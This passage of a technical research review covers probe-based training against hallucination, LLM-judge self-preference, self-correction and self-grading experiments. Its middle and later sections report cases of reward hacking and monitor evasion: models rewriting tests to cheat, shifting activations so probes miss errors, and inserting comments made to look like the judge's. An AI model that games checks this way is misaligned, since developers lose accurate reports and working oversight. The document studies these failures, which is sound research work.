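The researchers tested the policy on 999 prompts about people, medicine, law and academic citations, and Gemini again checked the claims. The full system, in which the probes also ran while the policy answered, made 58% fewer errors than the original Gemma. Whenever the probes flagged a claim, the policy wrote 32 responses, the probes helped choose one, and the system inserted it into the answer before the policy continued. The following counts are averages over the three training runs.

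| System | Errors per answer | Reduction added |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained policy with responses inserted, before counting any error as resolved | 9.6 | 35% |
| The same, after subtracting resolved errors | 7.4 | 13% |

Only the first 10% comes from the policy making fewer errors without help. This improvement is a side effect, because the reward applies to the corrections and retractions, not to the original answer.

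The largest part, 35%, comes from the effect of inserted responses on the rest of the answer. After withdrawing a date, for example, the policy may write more carefully and avoid basing further claims on that date. Much of this effect occurs without reinforcement learning. When the original Gemma wrote the inserted responses, errors in the text fell by about 25%, and the total reduction was about 31%. Training therefore accounts for a little less than half of the 58% reduction.

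The last 13% comes from resolving errors already in the text. The false date stays in the answer, followed by something like "actually, let me check that" and a correction or retraction. The probes catch 56% of errors. Of those, the policy corrects 22%, properly retracts 36%, and mishandles the remaining 42%.

About 15% of the flags are false alarms, or roughly one per answer. Before training, Gemma kept 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. After training, it kept almost none, probably because the published reward rules don't reward keeping a claim. The 58% figure already counts these damaged claims as errors.

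Fine-tuning on the same graded responses worked less well. With responses inserted, the fine-tuned model made 39% fewer errors, but without them it was no more accurate than the original Gemma. The researchers tested this model with only one random seed.

### Costs and side effects

The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search to score the responses for the first 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,000 in search fees. The probe-based rewards cost about $3,800, some 90 times less. This comparison leaves out the one-time cost of labelling the probes' training data, which would have been nearly $60,000 at the same price per search, assuming one search for each batch of ten claims and one for each graded response.

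The trained policy's answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original Gemma, so the policy did not become more accurate by saying less. With inserted responses, the average fell to about 59. Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers, without insertions, in 50.9% of comparisons, so their overall quality was about the same.

Scores on ten general benchmarks also changed little. The largest change was a drop from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. No other score moved by more than one percentage point. However, the test setup measured mathematical ability poorly. The original Gemma scored 23.3% on the MATH benchmark, far below the 83.8% that Google reports.

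Inserted responses derailed about 3% of answers. In one of them, about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy first made a successful correction, then wrongly stated that it had never heard of the case. For the rest of the answer, it kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final test, so its mistakes may not show up in the results. The same concern applies to Qwen in KLCF's FActScore test. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand while developing the labelling and grading, but they did not use an independent grader for the final results.

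### Could the policy learn to fool the probes?

Many safety researchers object to training models on signals from interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2022 warning from the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If a probe penalizes signs of a false claim, the policy might stop making the claim or keep making it in a form the probe can't detect. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* explains that critics worry this could ruin the tools people need to audit models.

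A policy can raise a probe's score $s$ in two ways, which correspond to the two terms of this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}\big[s\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s\big]$$

The first term makes high-scoring text more likely, while the second changes the score of the same text by changing the activations the probe reads. Suppose the policy wrongly corrects the date of Marsk's field guide to 1958. If the probe read the policy's own activations, the policy could keep the date and shift its activations until they resembled those of a successful correction. If the probe reads the activations of a frozen copy instead, the score depends only on the text, so the second term is zero. But the policy could still learn wording that makes a false correction score well.

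Prasad and colleagues found little sign of either problem. In testing, the probes caught 61% of the trained policy's errors using its activations when no responses were inserted, compared with 62% for the original Gemma. The two reward probes, which the policy had trained against directly, also remained effective. When they were used to choose among 32 responses, errors were resolved in about 55% of cases, whether the probes used the trained policy's activations or the original model's. Gemini's grades rose along with the probes' rewards, so the policy had not just found wordings that the probes wrongly rewarded.

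The first two probes were tested less severely, because the policy received no reward for avoiding their flags. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point", and the paper acknowledges that with more training, evasion could become easier than giving better corrections.

### Later experiments

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested probes that used the activations of the model being trained. In one task, Qwen3-4B wrote biographies and was rewarded for the number of facts, the share that were true, and overall quality. It learned to add many false facts, because the extra detail raised its reward more than the errors lowered it. Penalizing answers that a probe flagged did not help. An improved setup reduced hallucination by only 9 percentage points, while a strong text-based judge eliminated the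 increase in hallucination during training.

The biography probe was trained on other kinds of data. It caught 68% of hallucinations in that data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the model's training. The failure may therefore be due more to a weak probe than to the use of live activations. Goodfire's probes, by contrast, were trained on millions of labelled claims from the same model and the same kind of prompt.

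Wong and colleagues studied evasion more closely in a coding task where the model could cheat by rewriting the tests. The model first found ways of cheating that the probe had never been able to detect. Later, the model's activations also shifted, so the probe gave lower scores to the same text. This happened even though the researchers used the probe's score as an ordinary penalty and did not pass gradients through it, which removes the second term of the equation above. Leaving flagged answers out of training, instead of penalizing them, prevented the shift but not the cheating.

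The probe's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors, matched or outperformed real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Random errors give the policy no pattern to exploit. If a hallucination probe consistently missed false dates in one kind of sentence, the policy could learn to write that kind of sentence, even if the probe's AUROC were 94%.

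In a smaller experiment, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters to combine given numbers into a target sum. A probe of the model's activations distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 98%. Using the probe to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, but using it as the training reward lowered accuracy by 25 points. The policy had learned to imitate stylistic features that usually accompanied correct solutions. Multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the solution prevented this drop, but most factual claims have no such check.

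Goodfire's own follow-up is more encouraging. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained models against probes for sycophancy, cheating and harmful answers. In the experiment on harmful answers, a detector that used a frozen copy of the starting model led to fewer harmful answers, at the same level of usefulness, than probes the researchers kept updating during training. Harmfulness also remained easier to detect in the policy trained with the frozen copy.

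When Fel and colleagues passed gradients through the probe's score, the original probe became much less reliable, even in runs where the cheating stopped. Without those gradients, the probe remained largely reliable, but Wong and colleagues had found a clear shift. The two groups used different models, tasks and probes, so it is unclear which result would apply to factual errors.

When a probe stops working, the information it read may still be in the model. Fel and colleagues found that the information could move to a different pattern of activations, remain in a form that a linear probe can't read, or vanish from the layer. In most of their settings, fitting a new linear probe recovered it. For factual errors, a new probe would need newly checked claims from the trained model, so the developer would have to pay for outside fact-checking again.

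None of these experiments compares frozen and live activations on the same factual task. Prasad and colleagues also stopped after 360 training steps, when the share of errors the policy corrected was still rising, so it is unknown whether their probes would remain reliable with longer training.

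## Tests of how models judge their own text

Researchers have also used fixed texts to test how models judge their own writing, without training any model on those judgments. In some tests the model chooses between its own text and someone else's, and in others it has to correct a mistake. Few of the tests involve factual claims, so the results apply only partly to a pipeline that asks a model to list its own factual errors.

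### Recognizing and preferring its own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favor their own writing because they recognize it. They used "recognize" to mean only that a model can pick out its own text, without implying self-awareness. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B-Chat summarized news articles from two datasets that included human summaries. Each model then read an article with two unlabelled summaries, its own and one by another model or a person. The researchers asked it in one prompt which summary was better and in another which one it had written. The score was the probability the model assigned to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation because Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of cases when the order changed, and even GPT-4 did so in 25%.

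GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles was enough to raise their accuracy above 90%. A version's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognize them. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary, showed the same relationship. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. After the swap, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own, but only on one of the two collections of articles, and Llama 2 showed no clear effect.

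These results suggest, but do not prove, that models prefer their own text partly because they recognize it. Panickssery and colleagues also had no independent measure of quality, so GPT-4 may have preferred its own summaries partly because they were better. They did find indirect evidence of bias. If two models agreed about quality, the rates at which they preferred their own summaries to each other's would add up to 100%. The totals were higher, so on some articles both models must have preferred their own summaries.

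In self-rewarding training and Kimi K2, the judge compares several answers by the same model, so a general preference for its own writing should largely cancel out. A model that lists errors in a single answer has no other answer to compare it with, and may be too lenient.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how leniently 12 models judge their own answers. The models judged whether answers met requirements that a program could verify, such as passing a particular software test. GPT-5 wrongly approved 38% of the failed tests in its own code, compared with 2% of those in code by models from other families. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 30% and 17%. GPT-5's gap remained large at most levels of judging difficulty. On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, most models' gaps were too small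 to be statistically significant, and more reasoning effort did not reduce them.

GPT-5 can miss an error in its own code without recognizing the code as its own. If it misunderstands a programming problem when writing the code, it may misunderstand the problem in the same way when judging the code. A missed error does the same damage to an error-listing pipeline whatever its cause.

### Favoring predictable text

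Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed another explanation, that models favor text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to each of the $n$ tokens in a text $y$, given the prompt $x$ and the preceding tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has low perplexity under that model because it was generated by choosing likely tokens.

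The researchers used Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which people had chosen between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested.

Wataoka and colleagues could calculate perplexity for six of those models because they were open. In four of the six, the difference in perplexity between two answers affected the judge's choice in much the same way whether or not the judge had written one of them. Perplexity also affected the models' choices more strongly than it affected people's. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they could not test their explanation on the model with the largest bias.

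Perplexity doesn't seem to fully explain why models favor their own text. Pombal and colleagues looked at the quarter of programs that each open model found most predictable. Among these programs, the models were still about 1.5 times as likely to approve a failed test in their own code as in other models' code. The preference disappeared when the models failed to identify the code as their own.

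If a judge favors its own text partly because that text is predictable to it, hiding the author's name won't solve the problem. The judge could rate a familiar misconception too high, even in another model's answer, and a correct but unusual fact too low. A second model trained on similar text might have the same weakness. But Wataoka and colleagues studied general conversation and did not measure whether low perplexity (high predictability) makes a judge miss factual errors.

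### Bias or difficulty?

Because a model can be right to prefer its own answer, *Breaking the Mirror*, by Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), used three other models as referees to separate justified choices from unjustified ones. A judge model's vote for its own summary was "legitimate" if most referees agreed with it and "illegitimate" if they preferred the other summary. The referees came from different model families, an approach taken from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which acknowledges that stronger referees might give more reliable labels.

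Even an illegitimate vote doesn't prove bias. The judge wrote a worse answer to that question, so it may find the question hard and be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer. Self-preference is the difference between the two results:

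$$\Delta(x) = P_J(o_J \succ o_R) - P_J(o_K \succ o_R)$$

Here $P_J$ is the probability that judge $J$ votes for the first answer over the second, $o_J$ is the judge's own answer, $o_K$ is the substitute and $o_R$ is the better answer.

Suppose the judge was asked where the botanist Elin Marsk was born and answered Tartu, but the better answer is Pärnu. When it compares the two, the judge gives Tartu a 40% chance of being the better answer. When the researchers replace Tartu with Narva, another model's wrong answer, the judge gives Narva a 34% chance. Only the difference of six percentage points counts as self-preference, because the judge gives 34% even to a wrong answer it didn't write.

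The researchers applied this control to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | Judge | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
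| News summaries (CNN) | GPT-4 | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.4% | +11.7 points |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.6% | +9.1 points |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma-2-9B | 28.9% | +12.3 points |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

On news summaries, the task Panickssery and colleagues had used, there was no longer evidence of self-preference. GPT-4 was less likely to choose an inferior summary of its own than one by another model, though this result covers only 59 summaries. Some bias remained for all three judges on TruthfulQA and for seven of eleven on MMLU. Asking the judges to reason step by step did not reliably reduce it.

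The substitutes are not perfect matches. One wrong answer may be more plausible than another, and for TruthfulQA the labels came from other models' votes. But Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only substitutes that made the same mistake as the judge, or only those from models of similar ability.

For a pipeline that checks facts, the total error matters more than the part due to self-preference. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own worse answers an average probability of 38%. An equally capable but impartial judge might lower this by about 12 points. The other 27 come from the model's difficulty in judging the questions, and reducing them would take a more knowledgeable judge or outside evidence.

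### Attempts to remove the bias

Barzdukas and colleagues also tried to correct the illegitimate votes. Their judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They used steering vectors, lists of numbers that they added to the model's activations as it made its choice. They computed one vector from the average difference in activations between biased and unbiased votes, and fitted the other by gradient descent to make the desired vote more likely. They compared these vectors with a written reminder about self-preference and with DPO. The table shows the share of votes that each method reversed, so a good method has a high figure in the first column and low figures in the others.

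| Method | Illegitimate votes for its own summary | Legitimate votes for its own summary | Correct votes for GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reminder | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Fitted vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |

The averaged vector mostly pushed the judge towards GPT-3.5's summary, whether or not that summary was better. The fitted vector did less damage to legitimate votes but reversed half of the correct votes for GPT-3.5. DPO corrected fewer of the illegitimate votes and left most correct ones alone, so it may be the better choice in practice. (The figures for the vectors come from prompts that did not reveal who had written each summary.)

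In an error-listing pipeline, a similar push against the model's own text could help the model find more errors but would probably also cause more false alarms. Barzdukas and colleagues studied only one judge and did not test error-finding. They also did not control for difficult comparisons, so some of the votes they corrected may have been ordinary mistakes.

### Self-correction without outside information

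Early results on asking models to correct their own answers, rather than choose between two, were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, published in 2023 by Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues, found that models could not correct their reasoning without outside feedback and that trying could make their answers worse, according to a summary in *Cross-Context Review* (2026). A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing success with feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

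That work mostly preceded reasoning models, which often write "Wait" and go back over an earlier step. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) investigated why older models seldom do this, and found that they can often correct a mistake in other text but not in their own.

Tsui gave 14 open models without reasoning training the same mistake in two positions. In one, a user's message contained the question and the wrong answer, and the model replied. In the other, the wrong answer was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued writing. If $a_{\text{user}}$ and $a_{\text{own}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model reached the right answer, the self-correction blind spot is

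$$B = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}$$

A blind spot of 0 means that it made no difference whose text contained the error, and 1 means that the model never recovered from an error in its own text. On school mathematics problems with a planted error, the models recovered 88% of the time when the error was in the user's text and 18% when it was in their own. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across three sets of problems. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41%.

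Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89% with no training, so the models already had the ability to correct these errors. Tsui attributes their failure to fine-tuning data, which consist mostly of polished answers and almost never show a writer correcting a mistake. Human preferences for polished answers may reinforce this. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

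Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. DeepSeek-V3 recovered from 57% of the planted errors in its own text, and from 90% when "Wait" was added. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 91%. The pessimistic conclusion of 2023 therefore no longer holds for mistakes that a model can work out for itself, but it still holds for facts the model never learned. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) likewise cites earlier evidence that a model's knowledge of its own limits constrains self-correction.

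Neither of Tsui's prompts included an instruction to look for errors. GPT-4's loop included one and supplied the finished answer along with this new instruction, which is closer to Tsui's condition in which the mistake was the user's. The blind spot is therefore probably a greater problem when a model must catch errors as it writes than when it reviews a finished answer. As a precaution, a developer can present the answer in a new conversation as someone else's. This also avoids the inflated confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when chat models judged answers presented as their own.

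Presenting a model's own text as a user's may not help it correct many factual errors. Tsui also collected mistakes that two models had made and showed each model its own as a user's text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct corrected 5% of its 76 factual errors, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct corrected 11% of its 130. The models may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they failed to use it, and this test can't distinguish the two. Both models are old and small, but they are the only ones in the study tested on their own factual errors.

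### When the checker sees the flawed answer first

Supplying a source text addresses the model's lack of knowledge, but the flawed answer can still affect how the model reads the source. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this with image descriptions in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*. Suppose a picture shows a person being towed across water with no boat visible, but the description mentions a boat. A model that looks at both together may accept the boat instead of flagging it.

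In one test, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B described pictures, commented on its descriptions with the picture in view, and revised them. After several rounds, the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the picture rose from 7% to 8%. The model then listed the facts in the picture and the facts in the description separately, so that neither list could influence the other. With feedback based on the separate lists, the share returned to 7%. It fell to 5% when a fixed formula, instead of the model, compared the lists and chose which claims to revise.

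The rise from 7% to 8% is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so it is weak evidence that self-correction makes descriptions worse. Volcano, an existing method that also writes its feedback with the description in view, reduced the share from 6% to 4% on another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues also checked the feedback, using pictures of scenes where an object would be expected but was missing. Feedback written with the description in view mentioned the missing object in 5% of cases, compared with 2% for their full method. However, this count doesn't distinguish mentions that treat the object as present from mentions that correctly identify it as missing.

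The separate lists are still a sensible precaution against closed-domain errors in text. GPT-4's loop showed the model the prompt and the answer together. A developer could instead have the model list the facts in the library notice before it sees the summary, then compare the summary with that list. That way, the invented repair cost could not influence how the model reads the notice.

If a model writes that Elin Marsk was born in Tartu, one way to check for an open-domain error is to ask it where Marsk was born without mentioning Tartu. FactTune-MC uses this kind of question, but such questions can't expose an error that the model has firmly learned.

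## A self-grading experiment in which approval rose and accuracy did not

Experiments on fixed texts can't show what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts, because training changes what the model writes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on the verdicts. The model's approval of its own answers rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. This is reward hacking, which raises the reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure.

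### The loop and the hidden answer key

The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of word problems that each have one number as the answer. The loop resembled self-rewarding, with approval or rejection in place of a grade out of 5:

1. Qwen3-4B writes four answers to each of 128 problems. Each answer has a final number and brief working, because Zhou switched off the longer reasoning that the model can do first.
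2. The same model reads the problem and one answer, and scores the final number from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). A score of at least 0.5 counts as approval.
3. An approved answer and a rejected answer to the same problem form a preference pair, with the approved one marked as better.
4. DPO trains the policy on the pairs.

Zhou audited the loop in three runs with different random seeds. In each run, a program checked the policy's final numerical answers on 1,319 other problems against the known answers, which neither the policy nor the judge ever saw.

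Suppose the problem is to find how many pens Mia has left after she buys seven packs of six and gives away a third of them. The policy writes "7 × 6 = 42, 42 ÷ 3 = 14" and answers 14. Both calculations are right, but 14 is the number she gave away, and she has 28 left. A judge that checks only whether the working seems sound will approve the answer. If it rejects another wrong answer because of a slip in the multiplication, training on that pair of answers will push the policy toward the more convincing mistake.

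### Why the gap can't exceed the error rate

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the judge's true-positive rate (the share of right answers it approves) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it approves). Every approved answer is either right or wrong, so the approval rate is

$$A = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Before training, the policy's accuracy was 0.209, and the judge approved 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones:

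$$0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716$$

About 72% of the approved answers and about 97% of the rejected ones were therefore wrong. If the four answers to a problem were independent, roughly 70% of the preference pairs would contain two wrong answers. From those pairs, the policy can learn only which wrong answers the judge approves.

After training, accuracy was still about 0.20. Even if the judge approved every right answer, it would have to approve 92% of the wrong ones to reach an approval rate of 0.938.

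Subtracting accuracy from approval gives the gap between them:

$$A - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \le 1-a$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge approves, and the second subtracts right answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge approves everything, when it equals the policy's error rate, $1-a$. In Zhou's experiment the gap rose from 0.51, out of a possible 0.79, to about 0.74, out of a possible 0.80.

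If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, its approval rate can exceed its accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, however bad the judge is. But the limit applies separately to each kind of question. If the same model gets only 30% of obscure scientists' birthplaces right, its approval rate on those questions could exceed its accuracy by up to 70 points.

Larger versions of Qwen3 were more accurate but still approved most of their wrong answers after training. The figures in this table come from a subset of 128 test problems, which was slightly easier than the full set.

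| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Approval after | Gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 points | 84.1 points |
| 4 billion | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 points | 70.1 points |
| 8 billion | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 points | 66.9 points |
| 14 billion | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 points | 60.9 points |

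As a control, Zhou trained the policy on the answer key's verdicts instead of the model's own. Approval did not inflate, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. The inflation therefore came from the self-judge's verdicts, not DPO itself. The small gain also suggests that the policy, which couldn't reason before answering, had little room to improve even with a perfect judge.

When Google's Gemma-3-12B trained on its own verdicts, its approval rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. Approval fell slightly in the other two runs. The three runs where approval rose also produced longer answers, 40% to 44% of which exceeded the length limit, compared with 14% before training.

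### Other judges approve the same errors

Self-preference can't fully explain these results, because models from other developers approved the same errors. Zhou had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B judge the Qwen policy's wrong answers before and after training. The share that Llama approved rose from 48% to 57%, and the share that Gemma approved rose from 76% to 92%, although the policy had never trained on their verdicts. Qwen3-14B, which is 3.5 times the policy's size, approved 77% of the wrong answers after training.

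A panel of three judges did little better. Zhou passed an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all approved it, but the panel still passed 55% of wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. In the 55% run, the strictest judge alone passed 57%, so adding the other two had almost no effect. The panel would have passed 47% if the judges had made their mistakes independently.

Training on the panel's verdicts raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from approving 56% of the wrong answers to 85%. Training on Llama's verdicts alone still left a 40-point gap between approval and accuracy.

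Judges also share mistakes outside mathematics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that a specialized judging model made on HealthBench's medical questions. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. The median of their verdicts did not beat the most accurate single judge on any of the tests.

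These results may be compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that two models seldom have the same consistent false belief. Tan and colleagues had the second model answer the question itself, whereas Zhou's judges saw an answer and decided whether to accept it. A second model may know the right answer and still approve a convincing wrong one.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to be more careful did not help. The ordinary prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently, and Zhou tried a stricter version that added an instruction to reject the answer if uncertain. With the stricter prompt, the judge still approved 71.9% of wrong answers on 128 problems. One possible reason is that the reply format puts the score before the explanation, so the judge may give its verdict before working through the problem.

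The remedy that worked was to require the judge to write its own answer before using the policy's. A fixed rule then approved the policy's answer only if the two matched. On the pen problem, the judge would write 28, and the rule would reject the policy's answer of 14. The false-positive rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2%, although the judge could see the policy's answer the whole time. The judge's own answers were right 97% of the time. With the same change, Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate was 3.5%.

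Under this rule, a wrong answer can pass only if the judge makes the same mistake. If the judge's answer does not depend on the policy's, its false-positive rate can't exceed its error rate. Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these problems as a judge, so the limit is about 7%. The rate under the stricter prompt was 71.9%, far above this limit, so seeing the policy's answer must have influenced the judge. The rate under the remedy was well below 7% because two wrong answers to a maths problem often differ.

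Zhou also hid the policy's answer from the judge completely. On all 1,319 problems, this kept the false-positive rate at about 1% both before and after the policy had trained on ordinary self-judgement. The judge still approved 97% of right answers.

Zhou then used this independent solving as the training reward. In three runs, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas the ordinary self-judge's false-positive rate on the same problems rose from 65% to 89%. Independent solving removed the reward for convincing mistakes, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

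The remedy also prevented inflation in all three runs that used Gemma as the policy, with a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. The solver in those runs was Qwen3-4B, so Gemma was no longer judging itself. Qwen could also reason for up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra computation.

A judge that can't solve a problem gets no benefit from writing its own solution before judging. Zhou showed this with 120 programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge selected the best. No model was trained on the verdicts. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap between its approval and their actual success grew from 20 to 59 points as the number of candidates rose from one to 16. The share of chosen programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Making this judge write its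 own solution first widened the gap with 16 candidates to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the same change narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points.

### How far this applies to factual errors

Zhou deliberately kept the maths policy's accuracy low by switching off its reasoning. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B is 93% accurate, so approval could exceed accuracy by at most 7 points. When Zhou repeated the self-training with reasoning on, in a single run, the gap was small. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model will overrate its answers to questions it usually gets right.

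Reasoning doesn't prevent reward hacking on harder tasks, though. The programming models reasoned before answering and still had a large gap. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics with reasoning on. The judge was a smaller, frozen Gemini model rather than the model being trained. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell. Training on an answer key reached 77%. The trained model had learned tricks such as adding comments that appeared to come from the judge. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

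In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that every policy the team trained directly on a judge's rewards learned to exploit the judge. To fix this, the team used debate, in which a copy of the policy argues that the solution is wrong before the judge decides. With debate, accuracy reached 75% and did not collapse. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem first, but the critic learned to win by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer. They tested debate only on mathematics, where a critic can point to a faulty step. If an answer gives the wrong birthplace for Elin Marsk, a critic that doesn't know where she was born has no such step to point to.

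TruthfulQA was the closest Zhou came to testing factual claims. The judge approved plausible falsehoods there too, but training did not raise its approval rate. Training is more likely to inflate approval on obscure facts, which a small model often gets wrong and can't work out, but Zhou did not test them.

Applying the remedy to facts is harder than applying it to maths. Suppose the judge has to name Marsk's birthplace before it sees the policy's biography, and in 20 attempts it answers Tartu nine times and Pärnu, the right town, seven times. If $q(b)$ is the share of attempts in which the judge gives answer $b$, then

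$$\Pr(\text{judge approves } b) = q(b)$$

The judge therefore approves a biography with Tartu 45% of the time and one with Pärnu 35% of the time, so training on its verdicts favors Tartu, the false town. If the judge had firmly learned that Marsk was born in Tartu, it would always approve Tartu and reject Pärnu. The rule's limit on false positives would still hold, but it would not help, because the judge's error rate on this question would be 100%.

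In Zhou's maths experiment, the policy and the judge were the same model but seldom shared errors, because only the judge could work through the problem. Reasoning doesn't give the judge this advantage on a fact it never learned. Having the judge answer independently would still catch many careless mistakes. For example, if the policy wrote that Marsk was born in 1923 and the judge nearly always answered 1911, the judge would reject the date, whereas FactTune-MC's confidence score would not catch the error.

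Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (*No Free Labels*, 2025) tested what happens when a language model judging answers relies on its own wrong answer. They had experts grade models' answers to questions on finance, mathematics and reasoning. They then compared the choices the experts made between a right and a wrong answer with the choices GPT-4o made. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

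| What GPT-4o had to compare with | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Having its own answer helped GPT-4o judge responses to questions it could answer, but seemed to make it a worse judge on questions it couldn't. Correct references helped most on questions GPT-4o got wrong. In a separate test on questions GPT-4o could answer, references that it had written and people had verified worked nearly as well as references written by people.

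Access to evidence can matter more than the quality of the judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges check whether claims agreed with a source text. The judges' balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% without the source (50% is chance) and 78% to 80% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but did worse without the source than the cheapest did with it. In another experiment, a system's answers to questions got worse after it revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the source.

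The remedy also needs answers that a program can match exactly. Two numbers either match or don't, but "Pärnu", "the Pärnu area" and "a coastal town in southern Estonia" may all be acceptable answers to the same question. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders compared 624 answers with reference answers. They wrongly accepted five and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references did not include every correct answer. A training reward with the same fault would penalize correct answers with unusual wording.

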